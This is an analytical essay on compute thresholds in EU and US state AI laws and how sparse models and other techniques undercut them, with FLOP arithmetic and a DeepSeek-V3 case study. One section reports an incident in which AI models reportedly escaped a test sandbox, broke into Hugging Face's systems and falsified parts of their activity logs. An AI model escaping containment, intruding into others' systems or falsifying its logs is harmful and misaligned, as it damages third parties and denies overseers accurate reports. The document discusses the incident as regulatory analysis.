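# Sparse models, distillation and inference-time reasoning as a challenge to compute thresholds in AI regulation

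## What compute and parameter thresholds count

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI model's developer takes on legal or voluntary duties. Lawmakers set it as the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process that turns data into a working model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use such thresholds to identify the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Broadly, developers of models above a threshold must assess the risk that their models contribute to very large harm, and disclose what they are doing about it.

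Regulators chose computation mainly because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. Three techniques weaken this link between training computation and capability. Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Inference-time reasoning lets a trained model use more computation on each question. Each technique lets a developer reach a given capability with less of what the rules count. How far this undermines the rules depends on their details, especially how they treat two easily confused quantities, the size of a model and the computation used to train it.

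### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers stored inside it. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, multiplies these by its parameters and adds up the results. It repeats this layer after layer until it produces a probability for every possible next token.

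Training sets the parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. The later stages, called post-training, include fine-tuning, which continues training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Running the finished model is called inference.

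A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of speed, and the two are sometimes confused. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and European rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly describes the legal thresholds as operations per second. The thresholds are total operations, so even a slow computer will cross any of them if it runs long enough.

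### Estimating training compute

For most language models a short formula gives the total to a fair approximation. Let N be the number of parameters the model uses to process one token, and D the number of tokens in training. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, in which the model reads a token and predicts the next, costs about 2N FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. This involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass: one carries the error back from layer to layer, and the other finds the correction for each parameter. That adds 4N. The cost per token is therefore about 6N, and over the whole of training

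C ≈ 6ND.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula, credited to a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, along with several worked cases. One is a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. It has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

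6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters would pass 10^25 FLOP, the main European threshold, after about 17 trillion tokens. Passing 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, would take about 170 trillion tokens, or 17 trillion tokens with ten times as many parameters.

The Commission defines N in the formula as the total number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models it has in mind. In a sparse model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so N has to be the number used per token.

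The formula also omits some computation, which matters little for pretraining on short stretches of text but much more for training on very long ones. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token is compared with others in its context, the stretch of text the model processes at once. The formula doesn't count these comparisons, which take more computation as the context gets longer. The Commission treats the omission as negligible if a model's parameters far outnumber one-twelfth of the tokens in its context, a test that practically every language model passes. This test looks like a slip, because in a standard transformer the ratio of omitted to counted computation is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). With a width of 4,000, the omitted computation is about 8% of the counted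 computation for a context of 4,000 tokens, and about twice the counted computation for a context of 100,000 tokens.

Developers can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips working for about three months. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. It counts all operations equally, so using lower numerical precision does not reduce the total.

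The choice of training compute rests on a regularity called a scaling law. When developers train similar models with more compute, and divide it sensibly between a larger model and more data, the models' errors in predicting unseen text, measured by the pretraining loss, shrink along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in regulation, adds that improvements in loss tend to go with improvements in capabilities, which is the link regulators need. This link is looser than the one between compute and loss. Regulators can't use a scaling law to calculate the compute at which a model becomes able to help with, for example, a biological weapon, and the curve shifts when developers find better algorithms or data.

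### The lines in law

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models above the threshold. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law.

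| Rule | Line | What counts towards it | Who is covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, unless they rebut the presumption | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; line unchanged |
| European Commission guidelines, "general-purpose" model | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Training compute | Providers on the EU market, with exceptions in both directions | Non-binding, but the basis for the Commission's enforcement |
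| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | All developers above the line; strictest duties only with revenue over $500 million | In force; first review of the definitions due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Same compute and revenue tests as California | Enacted; amendments signed 27 March 2026 |
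| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Same definition as California | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Developers across the United States | House discussion draft |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations for reporting | Training compute | Companies developing such models | Revoked January 2025 |

The European rule is the most elaborate, and it is based on capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities until someone shows otherwise. A model below that threshold also belongs in the class, in principle, if it has them. But the European Commission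 acknowledges that, until it adopts further benchmarks, only the Act's compute threshold and a related one for modified models require a provider to notify it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they will often know before training begins. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Useful evidence includes benchmark results, forecasts of them, and details of the model's design and data. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because in the Commission's view a model with high-impact capabilities and good safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the provider has to keep managing. The provider's duties continue while officials consider the case. The Commission can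 also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online version of the provision, directs it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the load on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. In May 2026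 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change this provision. The official text as consolidated on 27 July still gives the threshold as 10^25, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gave the same figure in October.

The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, chiefly to document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission treats compute only as an indication that a model belongs in this category. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it can do just one kind of task. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

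California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets a compute threshold with no rebuttable presumption. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), describes two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only a large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of its risk assessments. The lighter duties depend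 on compute alone, so CSIS is wrong to describe the revenue test as a condition of any coverage. CSIS is also wrong to say that the law applies from January 2027, since the National Law Review, a legal news site, lists its obligations as already in effect.

California's threshold is harder to change than the EU's. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, and can only recommend changes to the Legislature. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour compute over most alternatives, despite its weaknesses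 as a measure of danger. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but a new statutory threshold would still need a vote of the Legislature.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state senate passed in 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with at least $100 million in compute costs, and had a separate category for models distilled from covered ones, with a cost floor of $5 million. The March 2026 amendments replaced the cost floors and the distillation category with California's wording. Illinois adopted matching definitions, though CSIS notes that it imposed more extensive duties, including compulsory third-party evaluation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirmed in October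 that all three states had enacted their laws.

Federal law has no equivalent. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would adopt California's definition nationwide. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which participating companies give the government access to their models before release.

### Parameter counts

Parameter counts have played a smaller part in the rules than compute, and have never been enough on their own to trigger them. Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with "at least tens of billions of parameters", but also required, among other conditions, that the model perform at a high level, or could easily be made to, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order set its reporting threshold in FLOP.

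Recital 98 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles, describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to count as general-purpose. The European Commission converted this into a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the typical figure it found among eight widely used models of very roughly that size. It reasoned that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single number.

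The eight models also show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. The largest, the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the worked example above, used the least compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. A model with a billion parameters used 6.5 × 10^23, almost nine times as much as the largest. A threshold of two billion parameters would have covered only the first of these three models, whereas the Commission's compute threshold covers only the other two.

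Parameters also appear in Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model regardless of its compute. Springlex's online copy, *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, lists the number of parameters first, ahead of the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. The annex, the recital and the American order do not distinguish the parameters a model stores from those it uses for each token, so on a plain reading all three refer to the total.

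### What crossing a line means

Crossing one of these thresholds selects a model for scrutiny and does not mean that it has failed a safety test. Any judgement about danger comes later, from the assessments that the law then requires. California defines catastrophic risk without reference to compute, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. Large developers must set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk, and test their models against them. The European duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks likewise begin after the presumption applies.

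A threshold can work even if most of the models above it turn out to be harmless. Their providers then do some unnecessary paperwork, though in Europe they can try to argue that their models should not be covered. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious failure, because the law may not require anyone to examine it. European officials can designate such a model, which offers some protection if they learn of it in time. The American state laws give officials no comparable power.

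Governor Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in September 2024. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

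## The case for training compute as a stand-in for danger, and how it has held up

Even defenders of compute thresholds accept the weakness behind Newsom's warning about small but dangerous models. *Training Compute Thresholds*, written by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calls compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy for risks of large-scale societal harm", but still recommends it for a limited purpose. Whether that recommendation is right depends on how crude the proxy is and how fast it is getting worse.

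### Heim and Koessler's argument

Their case comes down to five premises.

1. Models trained with more compute have a lower pretraining loss.
2. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable.
3. More capable models can do more harm.
4. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and calculate it before they release the model.
5. Outsiders can check the figure.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is the best first filter available. They say regulators should use it to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide what safeguards those models need.

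The first premise is the scaling law, and it has the best support. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss L falls with compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Doubling the training compute cuts the loss by about 3%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Later researchers revised the best balance between model size and training data, but still found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. The compute used to train large models had also been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, so there was good reason to expect each year's largest models to beat the previous year's.

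The second premise is only an observed tendency. The third premise covers more than misuse. Many capabilities are dual-use, so a model that can find flaws in software helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. A capable model that pursues aims its developer did not intend can also do more damage than a less capable one. And because people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, ordinary failures do more harm.

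The last two premises explain why Heim and Koessler prefer compute to measures that they admit would track danger better, such as tested capabilities or direct estimates of risk. A first filter has to be easy to apply early. Before a model is trained, nobody can test it or count its users, but the developer knows roughly how many chips it has booked and for how long. The company renting out the chips knows too, so a regulator could check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute costs money, a threshold also mostly spares small developers.

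They want the filter to alert officials to potentially risky models, and to make companies spend enough on finding out what those models can do. They would also let regulators attach precautionary safeguards to the threshold, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. In their view, Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act mostly used compute this way.

A claim this modest is hard to refute. Any filter will catch some harmless models, and Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with some of the dangerous ones below the threshold. The argument fails only if dangerous models regularly fall below the threshold, or if so many harmless ones exceed it that regulators cannot give the rest proper attention.

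### Hooker's objections

The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. The company condensed it for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

Hooker accepts that more compute lowers the loss. But she points out that researchers have established this regularity only for the loss, while legislators care about what a model can do, which is much harder to predict. A defender of compute thresholds can answer that a filter doesn't need precise predictions, as long as the models trained with the most compute are mostly the most capable ones.

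Her main target is that ranking. Developers can improve a model without more compute by cleaning its data, for example by removing duplicates. They can fine-tune it on instructions, train it on the outputs of a stronger model, or connect it to software tools and search. Sometimes a new design changes everything, as the transformer did in 2017. As evidence that such things can outweigh scale, Cohere lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 27B both beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B. (The number in each name is the parameter count in billions.)

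These examples compare models by parameters, but the laws use compute. Estimating compute from the developers' published token counts, with the formula from the previous section, gives a rather different result.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
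| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about five times the compute. BLOOM, despite its size, took about half as much compute as Llama 3 8B, so its poor results are roughly what we would expect if compute predicts capability. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because Llama 3 8B beat Falcon despite Falcon's fivefold advantage in training compute, and Falcon had come out only seven months earlier. All four models were trained with well under 10^25 FLOP, so they provide no direct evidence about the main legal thresholds.

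Cohere also cites research showing that developers can delete many of a trained model's parameters with little effect, and that on some tasks performance falls as compute rises. I don't put much weight on either finding.

Deleting parameters after training does not reduce the compute used to train the model. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested models trained with more compute on eleven tasks where performance had fallen with scale, and it kept falling on only four.

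Improvements made after pretraining are a bigger problem for the defence. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. The European and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so good post-training could in principle make a model just above the lower threshold as capable as one at the higher threshold with weaker post-training. They still recommend counting only pretraining, because scaling laws describe that stage and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. This explains why the extra compute is hard to use as a measure, but it doesn't account for the extra capability.

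Hooker's side also disputes the inference from capability to danger. A model's training data, the setting it is used in and its developer's safety work all affect the risk, and training compute reflects none of them. Cohere contrasts compute with thresholds it considers better founded, such as the one for low birth weight, but that comparison arguably supports the other side. Doctors use 2,500 grams to decide which babies need closer attention, without concluding from weight alone that a baby is ill. Heim and Koessler want to use compute in much the same way, and they agree that most AI rules should not depend on it.

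The two sides are closer on measurement. Cohere grants that compute is quantifiable, that outsiders can verify it and that developers often know it early, but objects that nobody has settled how to count it. Heim and Koessler reply that the exact method makes little difference when compute is growing fourfold a year. Their reply is fair for small discrepancies in arithmetic, but less convincing when the dispute is about whether to count an entire stage of training.

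The remaining disagreement is largely about speed. Hooker expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms will weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk, but think this might happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

### Three ways the link can fail

Falling compute requirements are the easiest failure to quantify. Suppose that the compute needed for a given result halves every h months. A result that takes C₀ today will then take

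C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated h from more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023. Their central figure was about 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14.

President Biden signed the order with the 10^26 threshold about 37 months before December 2026. At the central rate, a result that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 4 × 10^24 now, which is below even the European threshold. The slow end of the range gives 1.6 × 10^25 and the fast end gives 6 × 10^23. These figures extend an estimate from older models over three more years. The estimate also concerns the loss, so it can't be used to predict when a particular dangerous capability will require little compute. But a threshold that stays fixed for several years could easily be off by a factor of ten.

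One complication favours thresholds. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of the same period in small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, compared with an earlier estimate of about 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from improvements whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch to transformers. If that is right, better algorithms help large training runs most, and very small models catch up more slowly than the headline rate implies.

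California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (ETO, *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis lists their exclusion among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

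Models trained with equal compute at the same time can also differ, because one developer may have better data or post-training than another, or a different aim. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this. Cohere notes that the order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models using biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general one. The order plainly treated the same amount of compute as more worrying for some uses than for others. Moving the general threshold doesn't solve this problem, because models on either side of the new line will still differ in the same way.

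Developers could also deliberately stay under the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that the law creates a "regulatory cliff" and an incentive to stop just below 10^26. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly resistant to this tactic, since training with less of it generally produces a less capable and therefore less risky model.

That is true of large cuts, but on Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a developer who stops at 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 has a loss only about 0.5% higher, which seems a small sacrifice to avoid regulation. Heim and Koessler's argument also assumes that the model's design and training algorithm stay the same. A developer who changes the design, or trains the model on a stronger model's outputs, may be able to cut compute a great deal with very little loss of capability.

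Developers' temptation to stay under a compute threshold depends on the law. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and its heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues, for which the paperwork is cheap compared with a training run. The European duties are more demanding. Under either law, it would be hard to prove that a developer reduced compute to avoid regulation, because a developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model will want to use it anyway.

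Sparse models, distillation and inference-time reasoning can contribute to all three failures. As a technique spreads, it lowers the compute that everyone needs. While only some developers have mastered it, their models outperform others trained with the same compute. A company can also choose the technique in order to stay below the threshold. A regulator can respond to general progress by lowering the threshold, but needs other information to tell apart two models trained with the same compute.

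### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies keep the training compute of their leading models secret, so outsiders have mostly had to guess it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some were well below 10^26 FLOP.

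This is the most direct evidence so far against the 10^26 threshold as a filter. The threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, and a leading developer reports that it misses some of them. SB 53 still applies to a company if even one of its models is over the threshold, and "most" leaves room for that. But the law requires a company to publish a report with a new model only if the model meets the law's definition of a frontier model, so a model below 10^26 needs no report, however capable it is.

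The European threshold has held up better. McCandlish expected that a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has supported since June, would bring more Claude models under regulation. At least some of the models that California's definition misses must therefore fall between the two thresholds.

As reported, the disclosure contains no compute figure for any individual model, no names of the models below the threshold, and no explanation of what the totals include. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so whether some models fall below the threshold could depend on whether Anthropic counted those stages too. It is also unclear whether the totals include compute used to produce synthetic data or to train a model that others learn from.

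McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and said that compute remained an important foundation. "Better algorithms" could include sparse designs, distillation and training for longer reasoning, but it also covers many other improvements, and he did not say how much each contributed. His statement is therefore good evidence that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen, but weak evidence about the contribution of any one technique. It also gives no sign that Anthropic was trying to stay under the compute threshold, since a company doing that would be unlikely to publicise the fact and ask for a lower threshold.

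He also believed that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If so, equal compute can produce unequal models. But he admitted, according to IT之家, that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures, and companies tend to believe favorable things about themselves.

Two of Heim and Koessler's other assumptions look weaker after this. The first is that outsiders can check the compute figure. Anthropic's chip suppliers could presumably do so, but McCandlish said that people outside had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, so anyone relying on public estimates would have thought the threshold covered more than it did. The second is that the link might weaken only gradually. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. If that forecast is correct, a yearly review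 may be too slow.

### The Hugging Face incident and SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's law did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation.

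Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was talking about which incidents a company has to report, not about the compute threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

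The statute is slightly broader than that and lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations is part of this fourth kind and covers those "designed to elicit this behavior".

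A lawyer could try to argue that the incident fits the fourth category, because Mission Local reports that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI's test of its models' ability to hack was not obviously designed to elicit deception. The state evidently did not accept that the incident qualified. A spokesperson for the emergency office said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

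Most of the other evidence also points to the definition of an incident. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the episode. That bill also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, so his view makes sense only if he thought the models were above it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In November the Governor of California likewise announced a recommendation to expand incident reporting.

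At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the level of threat that makes an incident reportable, but she may have meant compute, in which case her remark would fit rather well with McCandlish's disclosure about Claude.

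The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, one of which it had not yet released. If they were below 10^26 operations, they were not frontier models under SB 53, and the law would not have required a report even under a broader definition. But the officials' explanation was about the incident, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed that, so McCandlish's account is at best incomplete.

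The episode is therefore weaker evidence about compute as a measure of danger than it first appears. A law can identify exactly the right developers, but regulators will still learn nothing from them if it requires the wrong information. GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, though the European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

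### How many models the lines catch

A growing number of ordinary models exceed a fixed compute threshold, even as the most efficient new ones stay below it. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, many more companies can afford the amount of compute that once only the richest could. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP (*Over 30 AI Models Have Been Trained at the Scale of GPT-4*). Its *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

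In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. These numbers depend on outside estimates of compute and on assumptions about future spending. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the counts above 10^26 may be too high, at least for Anthropic.

Even the lower figures would be a problem for the European rule, which presumes that every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. Most of the two or three hundred models above that threshold would be older or weaker. Their providers would still have to comply with the duties or rebut the presumption, and officials would have to review many files on models that nobody is worried about.

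Heim and Koessler recognised that this makes it unclear whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they achieve the same capability with less compute. Evidence that the models above it are fairly harmless is a reason to raise it, and so is the arrival of smaller companies that can't easily afford the paperwork. The threat can also grow as more people try to misuse AI, or shrink as society gets better at defending itself. Because the threshold is a single number, a regulator who raises it to exclude hundreds of unremarkable models will also exclude more of the efficient ones that most need examining.

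## Sparse models and the gap between stored and used parameters

Some of the most efficient models owe much of their efficiency to a sparse design, which uses only a small part of the stored parameters on any one token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes this as a dominant design for large language models. Sparse design lowers the training compute needed for a given result. It also makes "number of parameters" ambiguous, because the phrase can mean either the parameters stored or those used on each token.

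### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which compares tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately and usually holds most of a dense model's parameters. Most sparse language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router to choose among them. *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the early 1990s. The router and the experts all start from random numbers and learn together, so nobody assigns an expert its subject.

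DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because DeepSeek (2024) published nearly all the relevant figures. A token goes through four steps in each of the model's sparse layers.

1. The token arrives as a list u of 7,168 numbers. The router compares it with a list e_i belonging to each expert i, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1: s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i). There are 256 experts to choose from, so there are 256 scores.
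2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 248 do nothing for this token.
3. The eight chosen experts each process the token, and so does one shared expert that runs for every token.
4. The layer divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1, and combines the results:

output = u + shared(u) + Σ g_i × expert_i(u), summed over the eight chosen experts.

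The next layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go through completely different experts. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 work like this and the first three are dense.

If a few experts improve early in training, the router sends them most of the tokens, and the rest hardly learn anything. DeepSeek's main remedy is to add a small correction to each expert's score when choosing the eight. After every training step, the program lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

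### Compute follows the active parameters, memory the total

Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the model's parameters layer by layer. A sparse layer stores 257 experts with about 11.3 billion parameters in total, plus 187 million in the attention part and about 2 million in the router. For each token it uses nine experts with 396 million parameters in total, exactly the size of the feed-forward network in each of the three dense layers. A sparse layer therefore needs hardly any more computation than a dense one, although it stores almost 20 times as many parameters.

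Adding up the layers confirms DeepSeek's headline figures.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| 58 sparse layers | 667.4 billion | 33.9 billion |
| 3 dense layers | 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | 1.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | about 37 billion |

When the router skips an expert for a token, that expert does no computation in the forward or backward pass, and its weights get no gradient from that token. N in the formula C ≈ 6ND therefore has to be the number of active parameters.

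A drawback of skipping experts is that each one learns from only part of the training text. With eight of 256 experts chosen for each token, the average expert in DeepSeek-V3 processed one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens.

Unlike the computation per token, the memory a sparse model needs depends on its total parameter count. Every expert has to stay in memory because the router's choices can't be predicted, and a batch of many tokens will need nearly all the experts. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, while its active parameters alone would fit in about 74 gigabytes. Training takes several times more memory because the chips also store a gradient and some running averages for each parameter.

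### DeepSeek-V3 and the European threshold

With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, pretraining took about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A dense model with the same total number of parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The first figure is a third of the European threshold of 10^25, and the second is six times that threshold. Both are below the American threshold of 10^26. A provider who followed the European Commission's guidelines literally and entered total parameters into the formula would overestimate the sparse model's compute 18-fold, and might notify officials about a model that is below the European threshold.

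Hardware records show that the lower figure is right. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800s, an export version of the H100 that does this kind of arithmetic at the same speed. The lower figure implies that each chip averaged about 343 trillion FLOP per second, or 35% of the peak the Commission gives for the H100, which is plausible for such a large run. The higher figure would require each chip to average more than six times that peak, which an H800 could not do even with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work.

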